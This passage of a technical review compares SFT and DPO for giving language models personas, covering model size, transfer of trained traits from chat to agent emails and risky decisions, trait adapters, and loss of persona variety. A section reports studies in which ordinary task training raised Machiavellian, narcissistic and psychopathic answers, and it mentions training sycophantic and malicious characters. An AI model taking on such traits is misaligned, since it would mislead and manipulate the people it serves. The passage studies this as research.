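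When Li and colleagues put ten example dialogues in the prompt, their 8-billion-parameter model followed instructions so poorly that they couldn't extract meaningful questionnaire answers. They didn't have this problem with the 70-billion-parameter model. Training might therefore help a small model partly by removing the need for long prompts.

### Capacity and distant training text

Limited capacity could instead make small models gain less, because they can't learn everything in the data. PsyAgent's training text came from a 70-billion-parameter model, which may make it especially hard for a 1-billion-parameter model to imitate.

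In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) tested this with mathematics. They had two large models write several solutions to each problem, then used SFT to train smaller models on either the solutions to which the smaller model already assigned the highest probability or those to which it assigned the lowest. The table gives counts of the results on ten benchmarks after five passes through the data.

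| Trained model | Probable solutions better | Improbable solutions better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4B | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7B | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 8B | 1 | 9 | 0 |

After one pass, training on the probable solutions gave better overall results at all five model sizes, so the larger models needed longer training to benefit from unfamiliar text. The smallest models tended to repeat themselves instead of learning to reason like their teacher models.

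These models differed in more than size. The 7-billion-parameter one specialised in mathematics, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter ones belonged to a newer generation. Dang and colleagues also reported the best of 20 checkpoints on each benchmark, which can make small differences look more meaningful than they are.

Other work on reasoning fits the general pattern. In *MiCoTA* (2025), models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters got worse after SFT on long solutions from 32-billion-parameter teachers, while a 14-billion-parameter model improved. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small models usually learn better from small teachers. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics learned more from a large teacher than a general model of the same size did, so subject knowledge may matter as well as size.

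In PsyAgent, SFT helped the smaller model far more than the larger one, the opposite of what we would expect if distant text were the main influence. Persona writing may be easier to learn than mathematics, where one missing step can ruin a proof. A passage can sound more like Hanna even if the model misses half of what makes the teacher's version good. Capacity may still have limited the final result, since the smaller model ended at 58, well below where the larger one began.

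The rejected responses may also suit one model size better than another. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, used SFT and then DPO to train models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on code and mathematics. At each size, they varied only the source of the rejected responses. Wrong answers from a smaller model worked better than the trained model's own at every size. For a 14-billion-parameter model, replacing all its own wrong answers with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama raised accuracy on code from 59.7% to 63.3%.

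Rejected responses that were less probable under the reference model also worked better, provided they still resembled attempts at the task. In PsyAgent, the same scripted rejected response could be fairly probable under one backbone and very improbable under the other. The same training pairs can therefore give two models different amounts of useful contrast.

### Training settings that change with size

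Meng and Chen say they scaled learning rates "mildly" with backbone size, but they don't give the rates. Developers usually use higher rates for smaller models. If Meng and Chen did so, each training step would have changed the smaller model's weights more, which might explain some of its larger gain.

A difference in β can also be mistaken for an effect of model size. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists the DPO settings for eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, taken largely from their developers' own recipes. Seven use a β of 5, but the smallest, OLMo-2-1B, uses 0.5. With the lower β, each preference pair influences training for longer. Someone who followed these recipes and found a larger DPO effect at 1 billion parameters wouldn't know whether size or β had caused it.

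### Persona-following at other sizes

If larger models already follow personas better, training should improve them less. Several studies outside PsyAgent find that larger models do follow personas better, though not on every measure.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave expert and non-expert personas to nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and measured their accuracy on 27 tasks. In a regression that allowed for differences between families and tasks, larger models were better at matching their accuracy to the persona's field, so that a mathematics expert did better at mathematics than a history expert did. Size had no significant effect on how well accuracy matched the persona's education or degree of specialisation. In the later study of long conversations, Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a similar regression and confirmed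 that larger models lost less of their character over time.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Personas strongly affected instruction-following performance at every size, but they affected reasoning less in larger models. A persona's effect on a model's writing may therefore change with size differently from its effect on the model's problem-solving.

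Methods that strengthen a persona don't consistently help smaller models more. *PERSONA* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations so that it expresses a trait. The adjusted model won 78.4% of comparisons with the unadjusted one for Qwen2.5 at 3 billion parameters, 83.4% at 7 billion and 85.4% at 14 billion. But the best result, 90.8%, was for Qwen3-4B, so a change of model generation mattered more than a fivefold increase in size.

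*Persona Lenses* (2026) tested how models that read images view web pages when given personas with different interests. With a prompt alone, the gap between opposite personas was 0.02 to 0.08 at 4 billion parameters and 0.20 to 0.31 at 32 billion. A component meant to strengthen the persona widened the gap in eight of nine tests, but it added no more at 32 billion than at 4 billion. Removing topic names from the pages eliminated about 70% of the largest model's persona effect, so much of its advantage may have come from matching words.

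None of these methods is DPO. The smallest model in the DPO comparisons, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that Feng and Yang trained, gained almost nothing from DPO after SFT. That result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that smaller models gain more, although the tasks did not involve personas.

### An experiment that could establish a trend

Even if size has no effect, the smaller of two models will gain more half the time. Testing each on 1,000 personas measures those two models more precisely but doesn't show what a third would do. The two Llama models also differ in starting score and probably in learning rate, so their results don't show whether the difference in gain comes from size or from these other factors.

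A convincing experiment would need models of several sizes from several families. Four sizes each of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 would cover a range from about 1 billion to well over 10 billion parameters. If size had no effect, the chance of the gains exactly following the order of model size in all three families would be 1 in 13,824.

Every model would go through the same SFT stage, followed by either DPO or more SFT on the chosen responses, with equal computation. The experiment would compare DPO's gain over continued SFT across model sizes. Cai and colleagues provide a good template for keeping the prompts, chosen responses, starting model and training budget fixed within each size. With three repetitions, the second stage would require 72 training runs, which is feasible with small adapters.

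The researchers would tune the learning rate and β separately for each model and method, giving each the same number of trials. They could then use regression to estimate the effects of size and starting score within each family. ProfileAcc is useful here because the two don't always rise together. Additional conditions would test the remaining explanations:

| Possible explanation | Additional test | Result that would support it |
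|---|---|---|
| Less extreme answers | Correlate target and measured traits across personas | The small models' extra gain disappears |
| Weak self-descriptions | Give every model the same written descriptions | The difference between sizes shrinks |
| Limited capacity | Train for longer and test on new pairs | Small models stop improving earlier |
| Distant training text | Replace the 70B model's text with text from a smaller model | Small models benefit most from the change |
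| Unsuitable rejected responses | Match their probability under each reference model | DPO's gains become more similar across sizes |

A much easier first step would be to train Llama-3.1-8B on PsyAgent's existing data. Before training, it scores about 5 points below the 3-billion-parameter model, so a larger gain than that model's would suggest that the gain depends on starting score, while a smaller one would suggest that it depends on size.

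## Whether trained traits carry over to new settings, and what else changes

Traits learned in chat show up more weakly in other settings, and training often causes unintended changes in other traits. Both problems affect SFT and DPO, and few experiments separate the effects of the two methods.

### From chat replies to emails

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which applies DPO first and SFT second, offers a direct test because its models are public. It trained each of three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to adopt eleven characters: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, devoted to human flourishing, and malicious. A classifier then predicted the character from a reply. Its F1 score combines the share of each character's replies that it correctly identifies with the share of its predictions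 that are right. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among eleven characters gives about 0.09.

In one test, the untrained model wrote the first reply, the user asked for more, and the trained model continued. The test is fairly hard because the conversation already contains a generic assistant's answer.

In 2026, a researcher tested ten of the characters, leaving out the malicious one, in a setting less like chat. Each model worked as an agent, calling tools step by step to complete a task. It received a long system prompt listing the tools, followed by a request. The researcher simulated the tools' results until the model sent an email, and the same classifier judged the email's body. For comparison, the researcher scored first replies to 300 ordinary chat prompts per character.

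| Text that the classifier judged | F1 after DPO | F1 after DPO, then SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Second chat reply, after an untrained first reply | 0.66–0.84 | 0.86–0.95 |
| First chat reply | – | 0.86–0.94 |
| Email sent by an agent | 0.18–0.26 | 0.29–0.55 |

The email scores are above chance, so the characters partly carried over, some much better than others. The researcher also removed the tools and asked the models only to draft the email, which showed that most of the drop came from the agent set-up and a smaller part from the email format.

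Some of the drop may come from the classifier, which was trained on chat replies and could miss a character that a person would recognise in an email. People also write differently at work, and a nonchalant employee's email to a client may look much like anyone else's. A useful control would be to describe the character in the agent's system prompt and score the resulting emails. If they also scored about 0.5, the training would look much less fragile.

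The test provides little evidence about the separate effects of SFT and DPO. Adding SFT helped with emails, but no model was trained with SFT alone. The SFT stage also added 12,000 new transcripts, so the benefit may come from the new text rather than the SFT objective. The first stage wasn't plain DPO either, because Maiya and colleagues added an SFT term on the chosen responses and a KL penalty. Since the classifier's only input was the email, the test doesn't show whether a character affected the model's choice of tools or actions.

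### From a menu of options to an open decision

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did test decisions in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, although their models had 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wanted a specific degree of caution about money, defined by the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), with x in dollars. A coin flip between $100 and nothing has an average utility of −(0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5) = −0.684, the same as a certain $38, so the model should prefer a certain $40 to the coin flip. It should still take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5, so refusing every gamble would also be wrong.

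The SFT baseline was trained on 1,000 worked answers, and the DPO baseline on 600 pairs in which the cautious answer was preferred to the one with the highest average payout. Both datasets used lists of options with stated odds. Character training used 960 open-ended situations without such lists. The model wrote a response, and a frozen copy of the model, prompted with a description of the cautious character, assigned probabilities to the response's tokens. Training then moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

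Dhoot and colleagues then hid the decision inside a longer task, required a tool call, replaced the odds with words such as "likely", or removed the menu and let the model divide a budget freely. Across these four changes, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the baselines. The SFT and DPO models had learned to be cautious in the original format, but without a menu they often reproduced the layout of their training answers and staked the whole budget on the gamble.

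On the two Gemma models, however, the baselines did as well as character training or better. The Qwen comparison also uses the best of twelve character descriptions, which favours character training. The more varied situations may have mattered more than the training objective. The failure without a menu is still a reason for caution about persona pairs. If a developer trained Hanna only on requests she could accept or refuse, she might behave quite differently when the director asks her to plan the evening.

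As a side effect, character training also made all four models more likely to choose a reward now over a larger one later, although caution about money doesn't require impatience.

### Adapters for single traits

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) trained separate LoRA adapters to raise or lower each Big Five trait in six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, and a developer can adjust its strength by using W + sBA instead, where s is any number. Setting s to 0.5 halves the change to the weights, and setting it to −1 reverses the change. Adding two adapters gives W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂. The target trait mostly rose or fell steadily with s, and the effects of combined adapters were roughly additive.

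This could help with moderate personas. If DPO makes Hanna too reserved, her developer could turn down the extraversion adapter, without retraining, until her measured level is near 20. A second adapter could adjust her conscientiousness. But the traits aren't fully independent, so changing one adapter would probably shift the other traits a little.

Baines and colleagues followed the Open Character Training recipe, so their results again can't be credited to either method alone. Maiya and colleagues had taken the chosen responses from a larger teacher model and the rejected ones from the model being trained, so the two differed in quality as well as character. Baines and colleagues instead had the teacher write both, and found that the adapters then affected the untargeted traits less.

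They also trained a control adapter, using a character description that said not to vary on any of the five traits. This adapter should have changed the model's behaviour very little, but when users wrongly objected to a correct answer, it changed Llama-3.1-8B's apology rate almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Researchers who compare a persona-trained model only with an untrained one would attribute the whole change in apology rate to the persona.

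### Stronger persona effects with the same pattern

A DPO stage may mostly amplify the persona effects a model already has. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied personas written in prompts for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed one attribute at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how much this shifted the log-odds of choosing one answer over another. In three model families, they compared these effects before SFT, after SFT and after DPO.

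Multiplying all the earlier effects by a single number predicted the changes from DPO much better than those from SFT. The error left was 22% to 31% of what it would be if no change were assumed for DPO, and 63% to 97% for SFT. DPO had therefore come much closer to scaling all the effects by the same factor, while SFT had changed them unevenly. Smaller changes might be easier to predict this way, but the contrast was still clear in the OLMo-3 family, where the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts (27% for DPO and 97% for SFT).

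These training stages were general-purpose and did not target personas. If persona DPO works similarly, it would strengthen Hanna's reserve and orderliness along with any stereotype of archivists that SFT had taught the model. Preference pairs that isolate one trait might avoid this.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues also found that persona effects depend on how prompts are worded. In all six pairs of models they tested, a pattern fitted to answers from the original prompts predicted answers to reworded prompts less well than a pattern fitted to the new answers. A developer who changes the prompt template after training should therefore measure the persona again.

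### Personas that become more alike

A simulated town needs residents who keep their personas in new settings, but they also need to differ from one another, and persona training can reduce those differences. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, occupation, politics and Big Five traits. The models then answered the Big Five Inventory, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

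They measured three things:

- Fidelity is the rank correlation between a persona's assigned trait level (low, neutral or high) and its questionnaire score.
- Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one simulated persona about as close to them, in their answers, as their nearest human neighbours are.
- The effective number of options runs from 1, when all personas give the same answer to an item, to 5, when they use all five answers equally often.

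| Model | Fidelity | Coverage | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.47 | 3.36 |
| With persona SFT | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 0.64 | 3.23 |
| With persona SFT | 0.92 | 0.56 | 2.35 |
| With persona SFT and reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 0.38 | 3.58 |
| People | – | 1.00 | 3.69 |

After persona SFT on text about literary characters, the Llama model answered "3", the neutral option, 83.7% of the time. The effective number of options is the reciprocal of the chance that two randomly chosen personas give the same answer, which therefore rose from roughly 30% to roughly 74%. Fidelity fell less because it depends only on the order of the personas' scores. If introverts average 2.9 and extraverts 3.1, the correlation can still be high, even though the two groups' answers are nearly identical.

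A model can lose variety in this way and still look more consistent. Suppose Hanna's ratings on five extraversion items were 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 before training. Their average, 2.4, fits a fairly introverted person. The internal-consistency formula, 1 minus half the standard deviation, gives these ratings a score of about 0.49. If she answers "3" to everything after training, her score rises to a perfect 1, but she is no longer introverted. She would also give the same answers on a second sitting and never contradict herself. The problem would show up only if her answers were compared with her target or with another persona's answers. Reverse-scored items wouldn't expose it, because 6 − 3 is still 3.

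Xiao and colleagues measured consistency by asking each persona for three self-introductions and calculating how much of the variation in language came from differences between personas. For Llama, this share fell from 0.33 to 0.28 after persona SFT. Formulaic introductions can still score highly, though. The untrained Qwen3-4B had the highest score, 0.51, but 13.6% of its introductions opened with the same sentence once names and numbers were removed.

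The Llama model still gave varied answers to a set of moral dilemmas, where its effective number of options rose from 2.99 to 4.27 with persona SFT. Its neutral answers on personality questionnaires may therefore partly reflect trouble with that kind of test after training on fiction. But the varied answers weren't necessarily in character, since a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral answers for any model.

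Persona SFT reduced fidelity much less in the larger model, which might suggest that small models are more vulnerable. This is weak evidence, because the comparison used only one backbone of each size, and they came from different families. Xiao and colleagues didn't test DPO. Training on preference pairs with opposite trait levels would probably discourage neutral answers, but it could push personas to the extremes instead. In the untrained models that followed their personas most closely, the gaps between high-trait and low-trait personas were already far larger than those between groups of people.

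### Undesirable traits after ordinary task training

A model's traits can change even when the training data contain no personas. Vennemeyer and colleagues trained models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity tasks, then measured how often the models gave answers typical of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, known as the Dark Triad. They compared SFT, DPO, ORPO, KL-regularised training and two variants of SFT. One variant marks examples with a control label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The other, inoculation prompting, instructs the model to behave badly during training so that it won't do so unprompted.

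When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on mathematics problems, the traits changed little at first. At 400,000 to 800,000 training tokens, they rose clearly under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, with the largest rise under SFT. They didn't rise significantly under ORPO or KL-regularised training at any number of training tokens. Vennemeyer and colleagues report broadly similar patterns on the other tasks and with models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, although training on legal questions caused less change.

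They describe the effect as depending on scale, meaning the number of training tokens rather than the size of the model. The token budgets aren't large, and persona training can easily match them. For example, the 10,000 BIG5-CHAT dialogues for one level of one trait would total 800,000 tokens if each had 80 tokens. But persona training might not cause the same change, since text written in character is very different from solutions to mathematics problems.

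The comparison is uneven partly because DPO and ORPO also trained on unsafe rejected responses, which SFT did not use. ORPO may also have changed the model's traits less because the model learned less from it. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model's accuracy on mathematics was 60.0%, compared with 73.5% for the model trained with inoculation prompting, which learned the tasks about as well as the SFT model. KL-regularised training also brought smaller gains in ability. A fairer test would compare the models' traits at the same accuracy.

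### Whether a frozen reference keeps a persona stable

Undesirable traits rose under DPO, but it is unclear whether these results refute the belief that DPO's frozen reference model keeps a persona stable. The DPO formula that Vennemeyer and colleagues print has no reference model and applies β directly to the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. If their code matches the formula, the experiment didn't test a frozen reference, but if they used standard DPO, a reference was present and didn't prevent the change.

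ORPO is more informative because no version of it uses a reference model, yet the traits stayed stable. A model can therefore keep its traits without one, at least on these tasks. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term anchors the model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because SFT alone produced the largest rise. The stability may come from combining the SFT term with the contrast between responses, or from the slower learning.

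KL-regularised training does use a frozen reference, and the model's traits also stayed stable. But the penalty's coefficient was 0.001, so a divergence of 1 nat added 0.001 to the loss, whereas a correct token with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.51. A penalty this small is unlikely to have kept the traits stable, and repeating the training with several coefficients would show whether it did.

The control adapter in *Persona Cartography* gives another reason for doubt, because the model's tendency to apologise changed even though the adapter's training included a DPO stage. The SFT stage that followed may have caused this. Maiya and colleagues also added their KL penalty for stability rather than rely on the reference model alone.

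At best, the reference model in DPO preserves behaviour it already has. If Hanna and the rock singer give the same neutral answers after SFT, staying close to the SFT model keeps those answers alike. If DPO comes first, as in Open Character Training, the reference is the ordinary assistant, whose behaviour the developer wants to change.

A direct test would start from one SFT model and run DPO on the same persona pairs with and without the reference term, stopping each run when the target trait has improved by the same amount. If the reference term keeps a persona stable, the run that uses it should change untrained traits less, in emails and open decisions as well as in chat.
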